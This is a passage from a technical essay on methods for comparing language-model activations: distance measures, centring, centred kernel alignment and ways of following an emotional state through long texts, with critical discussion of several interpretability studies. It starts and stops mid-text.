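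Papadimitriou and Prince used Spearman distance, which compares two vectors only by how their entries rank in size. An entry of 500 has no more influence than an entry of 5 if both are the largest in their vectors. They chose a rank-based measure because a few oversized entries, with little effect on a model's behaviour, can distort other distances. They repeated their comparisons with word meanings using cosine and Euclidean distance and got nearly identical results. The choice of distance therefore seems to matter little for the starting vectors they studied, though it could well matter more in a model's later layers.

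Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after a rescaling that makes the noise equal in every direction, so noisy directions count for less. In brain recordings, the noise is the variation between repeated measurements of the response to the same stimulus. A language model produces essentially the same activations every time it reads the same text, so a researcher has to decide what to treat as noise. One candidate is the variation in a word's activation across different sentences, but this variation is the signal for someone studying the effect of context.

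No single distance is likely to be best for every dataset. *Measures of Neural Similarity* compared many distances with Pearson correlation, the usual default, in two brain-imaging datasets. Euclidean distance was one of the clearest improvements in the first dataset, while forms of Mahalanobis distance were the clearest in the second.

### Centring

Researchers often centre the activations before computing distances, which means subtracting the average over all n items from each item:

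ãᵢ = aᵢ − (1/n) Σ aₖ

The average of the four example vectors is (0.2, 0.4), and after the shift it is (10.2, 0.4). Subtracting the right average from each set gives the same four vectors both times:

(0.8, −0.4), (0.6, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.6), (−1.2, −0.4)

The two sets now agree exactly, and the correlation between their matrices goes from −0.24 to 1.

Centring does not recover the original cosine distances, though. The centred row of the table has a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the first row, and b and d now point in opposite directions instead of a and d. After centring, similarity is relative to the average of this set, so adding or dropping an item moves the average and can change every distance.

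Centring also makes cosine distance depend on the vectors' lengths again. If we multiply d by 3 before centring, the average moves to (−0.3, 0.4), and the centred cosine distance between b and c falls from 1 to 0.4, although neither b nor c has changed.

| Distance | Lengthening one vector | Adding the same vector to every item |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | No effect | Changes the distances |
| Correlation | No effect | Usually changes them |
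| Spearman | No effect | Usually changes them |
| Euclidean | Changes the distances | No effect |
| Cosine after centring | Usually changes them | No effect |

No useful distance measure can be unaffected both by adding the same vector to every item and by rescaling a single item. If one were, we could add some vector t to every item, multiply one item x by 3, and subtract t from every item, all without changing any distance. The other items would be back where they started, but x would have become 3x + 2t. Since t can be any vector, we could move x anywhere this way. The distances would be the same wherever x was, so we could learn nothing about x from them.

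The choice of what to ignore therefore depends on the question. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues are already centred, so cosines among them compare how each emotion differs from the average emotion. For the story of the fire, the choice of average could decide the result. Centring the words after the fire and the words after a dull story separately removes any signal that is equally present at every word after the fire, while subtracting one shared average from both sets keeps it. The shift of (10, 0) might be a nuisance that hides the pattern or the state we are looking for.

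Schiekiera and colleagues centred each noun's activation by subtracting the average over the vocabulary, and also ran the analysis without this step. They trained a regression to predict how similar two nouns were in a language model's activations from five other measures of their similarity, and tested it on nouns it had not seen. On average it explained 59 per cent of the variance with centring and 50 per cent without. This is some evidence for centring, but centring also changes the similarities that the regression has to predict, so the centred pattern may be easier to predict without better describing what the language model uses.

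### Filling the matrix and comparing it with another

These choices determine every entry in the matrix. The matrix for n items is symmetric, so we use only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. To compare two matrices, we list these entries in the same order for each and correlate the two lists.

We leave out the diagonal because its entries are zero in both matrices, and including these matching values can raise the correlation. In the four-vector example, the Pearson correlation between the original distances and the shifted ones is −0.20 when we use the six entries above the diagonal, and +0.19 when we use all sixteen entries. The effect is smaller with more items, because the diagonal makes up less of the table.

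*Statistical inference on representational geometries* orders the ways to compare the two lists by how much they assume. The strictest is the squared difference, which requires the distances themselves to match. Cosine similarity allows one list to be a multiple of the other but still treats zero distance as meaningful. Pearson correlation also allows a constant difference, so it assumes only that the distances in one list rise linearly with those in the other. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it assumes only that the distances come in the same order.

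*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends comparing distances by rank when matching a computational model to a brain, because a brain scan may distort the distances in an unknown, nonlinear way. This argument is weaker when both matrices come from language models, since activations are read directly from the network. It still applies when the second matrix comes from human ratings or a model's answers, where a difference of 0.2 might mean something different at each end of the scale.

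Ranking the distances also discards information about their sizes. *Representational models* simulated brain data from two rival accounts of how the brain represents finger movements, then checked how often each method picked the account that had generated the data. For movements of the five fingers, rank correlation picked the correct account substantially less often than the alternatives. Five fingers give only ten distances, and their order was similar under both accounts, so telling the accounts apart depended mostly on the sizes of the distances. The loss may be less serious with thousands of pairs. Schiekiera and colleagues used Pearson correlation on a random sample of 500,000 pairs.

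Matrices made from categories need more care because most of their entries are tied. In the part-of-speech matrix, every distance is 0 or 1. Nili and colleagues found that most coefficients can give such a simplified matrix a higher score than the true, more detailed one, and they recommend a version of Kendall's tau called tau-a. Kendall's tau is based on how often two matrices put a pair of entries in the same order. Tau-a includes tied pairs in its denominator, so a matrix with many ties can't reach a high score. Tau-a is slow to compute for large matrices, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends a variant of Spearman correlation that gives the average result of breaking ties at random.

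Whichever coefficient we use, its ordinary p-value isn't valid, because the entries are not independent. Moving one item changes its distance from all the others.

A correlation over all pairs can also obscure how well the matrices agree on close neighbours, because most pairs of nouns in a large vocabulary are barely related. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore also counted how many of each noun's nearest neighbours were the same in both matrices. Among the five nearest, the activations and the forced-choice answers shared 20 per cent on average. A matrix averaged over the other seven models shared 51 per cent. This local measure may be more relevant than the overall correlation for a question such as whether the model places "grief" next to "guilt".

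### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of this procedure and a common choice for comparing layers and models. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way of comparing neural networks. It starts from the centred activations of the same items in two systems and computes the dot product of every pair of items within each system. It then treats the two tables of dot products as two long vectors and takes the cosine between them. If X and Y are the centred activations, with one row per item, the result is

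CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

*Representational models* shows how to calculate the centred dot products exactly from the squared Euclidean distances, so the two kinds of table contain the same information. CKA uses this information differently, because it includes the diagonal, which here holds each item's squared distance from the average rather than zero, and gives more weight to items far from the average. In the four-vector example, CKA between the original and shifted sets is 1. Multiplying d by 3 in one set lowers it to about 0.94, so CKA doesn't ignore magnitude either.

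CKA stays the same if we rotate all the activations in one system or multiply them all by one number, but it changes if we stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues considered measures that ignore any reversible linear transformation, including such stretching. They proved that these measures give every set of linearly independent vectors the same score when the vectors have at least as many entries as there are items, as is usually the case with language models. With 171 emotions and vectors of several thousand entries, such a measure could not distinguish one layer from another.

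*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA and ordinary similarity analysis are both sensitive to unequal scaling of features and to duplicated or redundant features. Two networks can therefore match exactly by the paper's definition and still get a low raw score. Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale is informative, because networks with different random starting weights develop similar patterns along their directions of largest variation.

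A model can represent a state and still get a low score, because distances depend mainly on the directions in which the items vary most. If the topic of a text changes the activations a lot and its emotional tone changes them only a little, the matrix will mostly reflect topic. The emotional signal could be consistent and still have little effect on the correlation.

### How much the extraction changes the score

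Schiekiera and colleagues obtained activations in four ways, and their results show how much can depend on this choice, which methods sections often describe in a single sentence. The table gives the correlation of the activation matrix with four other matrices, averaged over all eight models and all their layers. FastText is an older set of fixed word vectors. The last column uses the average similarity pattern of the other seven models.

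| Text around the noun | Forced choice | Free association | FastText | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 natural sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Question about its meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.79–0.80 |

The models, nouns and type of comparison are the same within each column, and only the text around the noun differs. With forced choice, replacing natural sentences with task instructions raises the correlation by about a third.

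The activations match the answers better, but the main reason can't be that the model was given the instructions for the same task. The free-association instructions gave just as high a correlation with forced choice as the forced-choice instructions did. The correlation with FastText also rose, although FastText is unrelated to both tasks.

Schiekiera and colleagues think that averaging over natural sentences mixes different senses and topics, which weakens the signal from the word itself. The average for "bat", for example, would combine the baseball bat with the animal. In a fixed prompt, every noun follows the same words, so centring removes whatever those words contribute equally to all the nouns. This explanation seems plausible to me for the word's own meaning, but the experiment doesn't test it against other effects of averaging, such as the greater weight of activation vectors with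 larger magnitudes.

The extraction method also changed which layer matched best. With the three fixed prompts, the correlation with forced choice peaked on average around 30 per cent of the way through the layers. With natural sentences, it peaked at around 72 per cent. In a 32-layer model, these are roughly layers 10 and 23. Comparing the two methods only at layer 10 would suggest that natural sentences give a much poorer match than prompts, and comparing them at layer 23 would show a different gap.

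Differences between models add to the spread. The highest average correlation with forced choice was 0.55, for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions, and the lowest was 0.08, for Qwen2.5-7B with natural sentences. The two cases differ in both model and method, so we can't attribute the whole difference to extraction. With a range this wide, a single figure for how well behaviour matches activations would be misleading.

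A method that scores higher in this table isn't necessarily better for detecting a state. The fixed prompts work well for word meanings because they hold the context constant, and the 50-sentence average works because it averages over many contexts. Both reduce the effect of differences in context, which is the effect a researcher needs to measure when detecting a state. To find out how a fire in chapter one affects the activation at the word "bus" four thousand words later, a researcher has to read the activation at that word in that story.

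## Following a state through one long text

Schiekiera and colleagues could fill a dissimilarity matrix because they had 5,000 nouns. A state at one moment, such as at the word "bus", is a single point in activation space, so a researcher has to find more points to build a matrix. The meaning of the pattern depends on where those points come from.

| Where the other points come from | What the pattern describes |
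|---|---|
| Other moments of the same text | Which moments have similar activations |
| Test items that the researcher adds after different amounts of text | How the text so far changes the relations among the items |
| The same later words in two texts that differed earlier | Whether the earlier difference still changes the relations among those words |
| A fixed set of concept vectors | Which concepts the activation at one moment is closest to |

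### Comparing the moments of one text

The easiest source of points is the text. We can cut the story into passages, average the activations in each, and compute the distance between every pair of passages. If the fire put the model into a lasting state, the passages after it should resemble each other more than they resemble the passages before it. To test this, we could correlate the matrix of these distances with a hypothesis matrix that has a 0 for pairs on the same side of the fire and a 1 for pairs on opposite sides.

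A high correlation would be hard to interpret, because the story changes after the fire. It may turn to a funeral and an empty bedroom, and these passages would have similar activations even if the model responded only to the current page. A separate source of error is that nearby passages tend to have similar activations whatever happens in the story.

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, used this design on long texts that language models wrote without any task. Each model received one opening sentence, such as one about a baker who counted his loaves twice every morning, and had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens. In some conditions, a program inserted a change of subject every few hundred tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Ono Filho averaged the activations in windows of 64 tokens, moving the window forward 32 tokens at a time, then subtracted the mean at each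 layer and compared the windows by cosine similarity. Each text gives about 139 windows, or about 9,600 pairs.

In the main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, activations changed least when nothing interrupted the text. The average step from one window to the next was a quarter to a third as large as in the interrupted texts. But without interruptions the models soon began repeating themselves, and a model that keeps reading the same words will have similar activations each time. Someone who saw only the similarity matrix could mistake this repetition for a very stable state.

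Ono Filho also compared the 64 tokens before each interruption with the 64 tokens after it, leaving out the inserted words, and subtracted the change found at random positions. When the earlier text stayed available to the model, a change of subject added 0.01 to 0.03 to the cosine distance. When the program also made the earlier text unavailable, the added distance was 0.09 in an early layer and 0.21 in a late one. The activations also became more like those at the opening sentence.

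We would expect this if the retained text kept shaping the activations after the subject had changed. A simpler explanation is that copied text could keep the activations close to the earlier ones without any lasting state. Rotating the same four inserted sentences led the model to copy its own earlier passages. With an interruption every 150 to 300 tokens, 65 to 80 per cent of the windows that followed an interruption were mostly verbatim repeats. Ono Filho presents the analysis as descriptive and did not intervene on the activations.

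The position of a passage in the text can also affect the matrix. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that, in two language models, how strongly activations correlate with earlier ones depends on how far into the text they are. The activations also varied in more independent directions as the text went on. Artificial data designed to lack this dependence on position showed almost none of either effect. So a difference between early and late passages may have nothing to do with the fire. A dull story of the same length, cut at the same positions, would show how much of the difference comes from position alone.

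### Returning with the same test items

We can avoid comparing different passages by keeping the items fixed and changing what comes before them. Suppose the items are fifty short sentences, including "A bus stopped at the corner." We cut the story off after 500, 1,000 or 4,000 words, make fifty copies of each version, and add a different sentence to the end of each copy. This gives us fifty activations and a full dissimilarity matrix at each stopping point. The sentences can't influence each other because each has its own copy of the story.

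This tests for a state quite directly, because we give the model the same input each time and see whether it processes it differently.

In 2019, Abnar and colleagues introduced the general method as representational stability analysis, which compares a model with itself after a change in one condition, in their case the amount of earlier text. They used the words of the Harry Potter chapter, in four blocks of between 1,411 and 1,853 words. In the shortest setting, a model received only the target word. The next setting added the earlier words of the current sentence, and longer settings added whole earlier sentences. For each setting, they computed the cosine between the model's activations for every two words, then used the Pearson correlation to compare the resulting matrices across settings. A high correlation meant that the extra text had hardly changed the pattern.

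Two of the models, ELMO and GoogleLM, were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries a fixed-size vector from each word to the next, so it has a continuously maintained state, which a transformer such as BERT lacks.

Once the recurrent networks had about three sentences of earlier text, adding more made little difference to their similarity patterns. BERT's pattern kept changing with each added sentence, at a roughly constant rate. Abnar and colleagues attribute this to attention, which gives BERT access to distant words as directly as to near ones. If they are right, a running state is neither necessary nor sufficient for earlier text to have a lasting influence.

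Sensitivity to context also differed between layers. In the recurrent networks, the second (and last) layer was more sensitive than the first, which might mean that the first handles the local context and the last combines information over a longer stretch. In BERT, the first layer was more sensitive than the twelfth. The layer to examine for a lasting effect could therefore depend on the architecture.

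However, a pattern that keeps changing doesn't show that the model keeps track of the story. Adding a sentence at the front also moves the target word to a later position, and BERT receives position as part of its input, so some of the constant change may come from that. Abnar and colleagues treat sensitivity to context as an imperfect sign of deeper processing. It would be useful to compare the fire with a dull event of the same length, with the same number of words before each test sentence.

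Stability analysis also measures only how much the similarity pattern changed. We can't tell from a correlation of 0.8 between two matrices whether the items moved towards sadness or towards something else. We would also have to check the average shift, because a shift common to all fifty sentences leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged.

A text can also rearrange the pattern itself. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words made by stepping from one grid neighbour to the next, and the model had to predict the next word. At each point in the sequence, they averaged each word's activations over the previous 50 tokens. To measure how well these averages matched the grid, they computed

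E = Σ A(i, j) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. This is the sum of the entries for neighbouring words in a matrix of squared Euclidean distances. E fell as the sequence got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. In a version with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but nearly opposite each other in layer 26, because they had been placed on opposite sides of the ring.

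When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two directions in which the activations varied most still showed the ordinary weekly cycle. The new order appeared in the third and fourth directions, yet with enough context the model followed it well. In such a case, the matrices from before and after could stay highly correlated, because distances depend mostly on the directions of largest variation. A stable matrix is therefore weak evidence that nothing relevant has changed.

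Lampinen and colleagues used the same design without a similarity matrix. They replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B and added yes-or-no questions after different numbers of turns. For each question, they supplied both answers in turn, read the activation at each answer, and measured how far apart the right and wrong answers were along a "factual" direction.

In one script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The readings alternated with the role the model was playing, which looks more like a signal that follows the current role than one that builds up with each turn. If we tested only after every second message, we would always measure the same role and might wrongly conclude that the state was steady.

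The readings changed much less after stories than after role-play conversations. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more. Although these readings were of factuality, not emotion, reading about a fire may likewise change how a model processes later sentences less than playing the girl in a conversation would.

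Lampinen and colleagues warn that asking a question may itself shift the activations. Any test item could do the same. "A bus stopped at the corner" is unlikely to make the model retrieve the fire, but "The girl set the table for three" might. We could include both kinds of sentence. If only the activations for the relevant sentences change after the fire, a returning signal or stored information is more likely than a constant signal.

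### Sliding a window across matched texts

Test items interrupt the story, so we can only sample it at chosen points. We can also hold the words constant by writing two versions of a text that differ in only one place. We then move a short window along both and compare the patterns at each position.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a similar method to study whether models rely on the reasoning they write before an answer. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three tasks: matching brackets, drawing logical conclusions and solving school arithmetic problems. For each task, they took 100 problems with written solutions and made copies in which they corrupted one step, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", and removed all later steps.

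The similarity analysis used a layer halfway through each model. At every token position, it took three consecutive activations from each problem and compared them all in one matrix, with 1 minus the Pearson correlation as the distance. It built a second matrix in the same way from the corrupted versions, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two. The paper is inconsistent about which tokens were used. The method description refers to complete token sequences, while the summary of settings lists only the last token of each reasoning step. If only those last tokens were used, the three activations would cover three reasoning steps rather than three neighbouring tokens.

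The window is short, but the matrix is large because it pools many problems. With 100 problems, it would contain 300 activations and 44,850 pairs, of which only 300, or 0.7 per cent, would come from the same problem. The score therefore describes almost entirely how the problems differ at a given position, rather than how the activations develop within one solution.

For the three models, the scores were 0.55 to 0.57 in arithmetic, 0.42 to 0.48 with brackets and 0.18 to 0.25 in logic. Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the model's confidence in the right answer was lost when they corrupted a step. This makes it possible to compare the two measures:

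| Task and model | Correlation of clean and corrupted patterns | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.18 | 84% |
| Logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 21% |
| Logic, Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | −52% |
| Arithmetic, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.56 | 96% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 97% |
| Arithmetic, Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 61% |

The negative figure means that Gemma became more confident in the right answer after the corruption. The score evidently can't serve as a general measure of how much a change affects the model's confidence. The logic results alone might suggest that a more disturbed pattern goes with more reliance on the reasoning, but in arithmetic the patterns changed less than in logic and confidence fell further.

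We also can't learn much about persistence from this experiment. The two versions are identical up to the corrupted word, and the activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the activations must be identical up to that point too. Any effect can only appear from the corrupted word onward, and the corrupted versions end soon after it. To follow a state, we need two texts that differ early and then match for a long stretch. For example, two versions of the story could differ in the fire scene and share the next four thousand words. With a hundred such pairs, we could plot the correlation at each position and see whether it returns to 1.

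With just one pair of stories, we need a longer window. Three tokens give only three distances, while 64 tokens give 2,016. But with a 64-token window, we can't tell at which word something changed. The texts also have to match word for word. If the model writes its own continuation, the two versions soon diverge, and the windows will differ because they contain different words.

With this design, we can also detect a signal that shifts all the words equally. Both texts come from one model and contain the same words, so we can measure the distance from "bus" in one version to "bus" in the other.

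### Anchor profiles

None of these comparisons tells us what the activation has moved towards. For that, we need reference points with known meanings.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, described each item by its cosines with a fixed set of other items, called anchors. They wanted to compare networks that had learned similar relations but used different coordinates. In one test, they compared two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 English words. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine of 0.01. When they replaced each vector with its cosines to 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the average rose to 0.86.

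The method needs no training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes it as multiplying matrices to compute cosines. Adding the same vector to every activation would change these cosines, but Moschella and colleagues assume that normalisation inside the network keeps the activations centred. In a language model, explicitly subtracting an average is safer.

The anchors also limit what a profile can show. For a classification task, Moschella and colleagues recommend taking anchors from every class. To follow emotions, we can use emotion vectors as anchors. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, made 23 of them for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in much the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues did for Claude. It used layer 21 activations from 125 stories for each emotion. Comparing any activation at that layer with the 23 vectors gives a profile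 of 23 numbers.

Let h(t) be the activation at moment t, m a mean activation, and v(k) the vector for concept k. The profile's entry for that concept is

p_k(t) = cos(h(t) − m, v(k))

and the stability of the profile between two moments is the correlation between the two lists:

stability(t, t′) = corr(p(t), p(t′))

We should compute m from a varied set of other texts and keep it fixed. If we computed m from the part of the story after the fire, subtracting it would remove any signal that stays constant throughout that part.

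Suppose we have four concepts, and just after the fire the profile is

(0.30, 0.10, −0.20, −0.20)

A few thousand words later it is

(0.06, 0.02, −0.04, −0.04)

The second profile is the first multiplied by 0.2, so every entry has fallen by four fifths and the correlation between the profiles is 1. If the length of h(t) − m is the same at both moments, the activation strength for every concept has also fallen by four fifths. Someone who looked only at the first concept would see a drop from 0.30 to 0.06 and might decide that the state was nearly gone, even though the pattern across concepts is unchanged.

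Real readings also contain noise, which here comes mostly from the current words. Even "bus" has some similarity to each emotion vector. If this adds a random amount of about 0.05 to each of the four entries, the typical length of the noise is √4 × 0.05, or 0.10. The first profile has a length of 0.42, well above that. The second has a length of 0.085, so the noise is larger than the signal.

If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the correlation between the two noisy profiles averages about 0.7 and falls below 0.5 roughly one time in five. From a single reading, we could easily conclude that the state had changed when it had only faded. With so few concepts, it is also common to conclude that the state had persisted when it was gone. If nothing remained of it at the later moment, noise alone would produce a correlation above 0.7 about 15 per cent of the time.

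Using more concepts makes the result more reliable but doesn't remove the noise. With 171 entries of the same typical size and independent noise, the correlation would be close to 0.63 nearly every time, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 0.2. But a word that happens to raise "grief" will probably raise "sorrow" too, so 171 emotion vectors provide far fewer than 171 independent readings.

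Averaging over tokens helps more directly. In the four-concept example, averaging over 25 tokens with independent noise would reduce the noise from 0.05 to 0.01 and bring the expected correlation back to about 0.99. The gain would be smaller in a real passage because nearby words share a subject, so their noise isn't independent. Averaging would also dilute a brief signal.

A profile is thus a set of strength readings with their common scale removed. If all the readings fade by the same proportion, the profile doesn't change, but it can still be lost if the noise is larger than the remaining signal. Comparing pattern and strength on the same text would show how evenly real signals fade. The correlation also ignores any amount added equally to every entry, so it would miss an equal rise in all the emotions.

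Anchors can change meaning during a text, as the "factual" direction did in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied. In the method of Moschella and colleagues, the anchors pass through the same network as the other items, so a rotation of the whole space affects both and leaves their cosines unchanged. Concept vectors computed once, from separate stories, would not rotate with the activations. If reading about the fire rotated the activations, the profile would therefore change even if the relations among concepts did not. One could combine anchor profiles with test items by adding the anchor stories after the text so far and recomputing the vectors at each point. But this would be slow, and reading a few hundred sad or happy stories would probably alter the state being measured.

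### Paths through stories

If we compute a profile after every sentence of a story, the sequence of profiles forms a path. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) traces such paths for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 2,500 short synthetic stories for training and 500 for testing.

After each sentence of a story, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how well each of six emotions described the story so far. For each emotion, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The six ratings work like an anchor profile made from answers instead of activations. In a separate run, they gave the model the story without any questions and recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence.

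The ratings follow the plot. In one story, happiness drops when the hero falls into a hole, and sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down. Both changes reverse when he rescues them. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings in new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Meandering on Manifolds*, the research company Goodfire's account of its own work, cites this accuracy as a reason to trust the ratings, because the model had not been asked about emotions when it produced the activations the probes used.

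Bigelow and colleagues drew the paths using UMAP, which places points from a high-dimensional space on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours close. They made one map from the ratings and another from the activations, and measured the distances between the centres of the six emotions on each. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.92. Distances on the ratings map also correlated at 0.93 with distances based on how people had rated emotion words for pleasantness and intensity.

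Six emotions give only fifteen distances, so a few well-separated groups are enough for a high correlation. The researchers also repeated the comparison with six arbitrary concepts, chosen as a set without a clear structure, and still found a correlation of 0.71. Much of the agreement between the maps may therefore have little to do with emotion. The probes gave a similar result, with an error of 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts.

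The questions are about the story as a whole, so the ratings are only limited evidence of the model's state at a given word. If a boy dies in a fire, the story is still sad when a bus later stops at the corner. The model could give the right rating there by looking back at the fire when asked, even if the activation at "corner" contained nothing about the fire.

The probes are better evidence because they use activations from the run without questions. They show that activations at the ends of sentences correlate with the overall tone, but a low average error doesn't tell us how much of that correlation comes from the latest sentence, since in most stories a sad scene contains sad sentences. We could separate the effect of the latest sentence from that of the overall tone by giving the model each final sentence alone, or by ending different stories with the same neutral sentence. If the probe's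 output still differed between stories after the neutral sentence, that would support a constant signal like the one Sofroniew and colleagues looked for, although it would track a story's tone rather than a speaker's emotion.

The drawn paths are weaker evidence than they seem. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the maps to the sentences with the most extreme ratings for each emotion, then placed all the other sentences on them. This gives even a neutral sentence a position among the emotions, so the sentence about the bus would have one whether or not its activation retained anything from the fire.

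## How stable the similarity pattern has proved in language models

A position on a map of emotions is informative only if the map stays the same between readings. Researchers have mostly tested this by computing the similarities among concept vectors, then repeating the computation at another layer, in another model or on other text. Agreement is often above 0.99.

Even a stable map doesn't show which state the model is in, just as an accurate street map of London doesn't show where anyone is. Researchers can finish a map of 171 emotions before the model processes any text about the fire, so the map doesn't change when the model reaches "bus". Locating the model on the map takes a separate measurement, which has its own errors.

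### From layer to layer

Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosines among their emotion vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then took the cosine between each pair of the resulting matrices. They describe the pattern as relatively stable, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones. They treat this as an unsurprising sanity check, since they expect that a simple embedding model would produce a similar structure from the same stories.

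Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, quantified both points by repeating the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The base version has had no training as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories following the original design, and Hollowell ran them through Gemma. The table compares Gemma's map at different depths with its map at layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

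| Layers | Agreement with layer 31 | Nearest ten emotions shared with layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting vectors only) | 0.882 | – |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 |

For the first row, Hollowell averaged the starting vectors of the tokens in each story, so this version of the map depends only on which words the stories use. Its agreement with layer 31 is 0.88, and that figure barely rises over the first 22 layers. Stories about grieving characters use different words from stories about jubilant ones, and that difference seems to be enough to produce much of the map. Agreement of 0.89 between two layers is therefore weak evidence that either represents more than vocabulary.

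The score also allows large differences. At 0.89, about three of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours differ from those at layer 31. The second-largest direction of variation at layer 31 has a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is. The corresponding correlation in the starting vectors is only 0.18. The starting vectors may hold some information about arousal along other directions, as some middle layers do, but Hollowell concludes that the network has to build most of it.

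Hollowell got almost identical scores using the Pearson correlation between matrices, which makes sense. Subtracting the average emotion vector from each of the 171 vectors makes them add up to zero. If they have similar lengths, the cosines between different emotions then average about −1/170. The Pearson correlation subtracts this average, which changes very little because it is so close to zero.

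The drop in the last five layers is harder to explain. Hollowell links it to a sudden fall in the norm of the activations near the end of the network, but changing a vector's length alone can't alter a cosine. Hollowell's follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, found the drop again with recomputed vectors but did not establish its cause. In that paper, the final layer also lowered the average agreement among seven sampled layers in the second half of the base 27B model. The average was 0.949, against 0.992 to 0.993 in five related models, and rose to 0.994 when the final layer was excluded.

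### From model to model

The follow-up covers Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests). All six models processed the same stories.

Two maps could differ just because of which stories went into them. To measure this, the study drew 1,200 stories at random, with repeats allowed, from each emotion's 1,200 and recomputed the map. It did this 1,000 times per model and compared the resulting maps in pairs. In every model, 95 per cent of the pairs agreed at 0.9976 or higher. Nine comparisons between models that differed in either size or tuning gave 0.9917 to 0.9964. The models therefore differ slightly more than the choice of stories would explain.

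The 0.9976 is best understood as a margin of error for the map, and it shows that 1,200 stories per emotion are plenty. It doesn't come from reading the same model at two moments, and it isn't evidence that the anchor profile at "bus" would stay the same if the story used different words.

The study also tested whether one model's vectors could predict another's. The models have vectors of different lengths, so it looked for a single rotation and overall rescaling that would map the emotions of the base 2B model onto those of the base 27B model. It fitted this transformation on four fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the rest, repeating the process until it had predicted every emotion once. All 171 predictions were closest to the correct emotion's vector. The transformation can't be adjusted for individual emotions, so this could only happen if the two models arrange the emotions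 in much the same way.

But the prediction worked just as well with the starting vectors. The study also split the story topics in half and built one set of vectors from each half. Word counts alone matched an emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other about 88 per cent of the time, as often as the models' vectors did. The six models may well agree because they were given the same words. They also share a tokenizer and much of their training history, so the result might not extend to unrelated models.

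Individual emotions can also move even when overall agreement is high. When the study aligned the two leading directions of each base model with those of its tuned version, "regretful", "guilty" and "remorseful" were among the 13 emotions, out of 171, that had moved furthest at every model size. Anyone tracking guilt through a conversation would have to check those vectors separately.

Groups of emotions are less stable than the similarities between individual emotions. The study sorted the vectors into ten families with k-means, a clustering method that starts from random points. Within the same model, different starting points produced families that matched at only 0.66 to 0.72 on an index where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Close neighbours mostly stayed together, but the boundaries between families moved. A reading that changes from one family to another may therefore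 reflect where k-means happened to place the boundary.

### Beyond the stories

The maps so far all come from stories that Claude wrote to illustrate emotions. Hollowell also tested whether the pattern shows up in ordinary web text, books and chat logs. For each token, Hollowell measured the activation strength along each of the 171 emotion vectors, then correlated these readings across tokens for every two emotions to see which tend to rise and fall together. Across all 14,535 pairs, these correlations agreed with the cosines between the vectors at r = 0.907. Centring the readings within each document, to remove differences in topic, lowered r only to 0.895.

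That figure looks like strong support for the map, but some of the agreement comes from the mathematics. Let uᵢ be the vector for emotion i, rescaled to length 1. The covariance between the readings for two emotions is

cov(i, j) = uᵢᵀ C uⱼ

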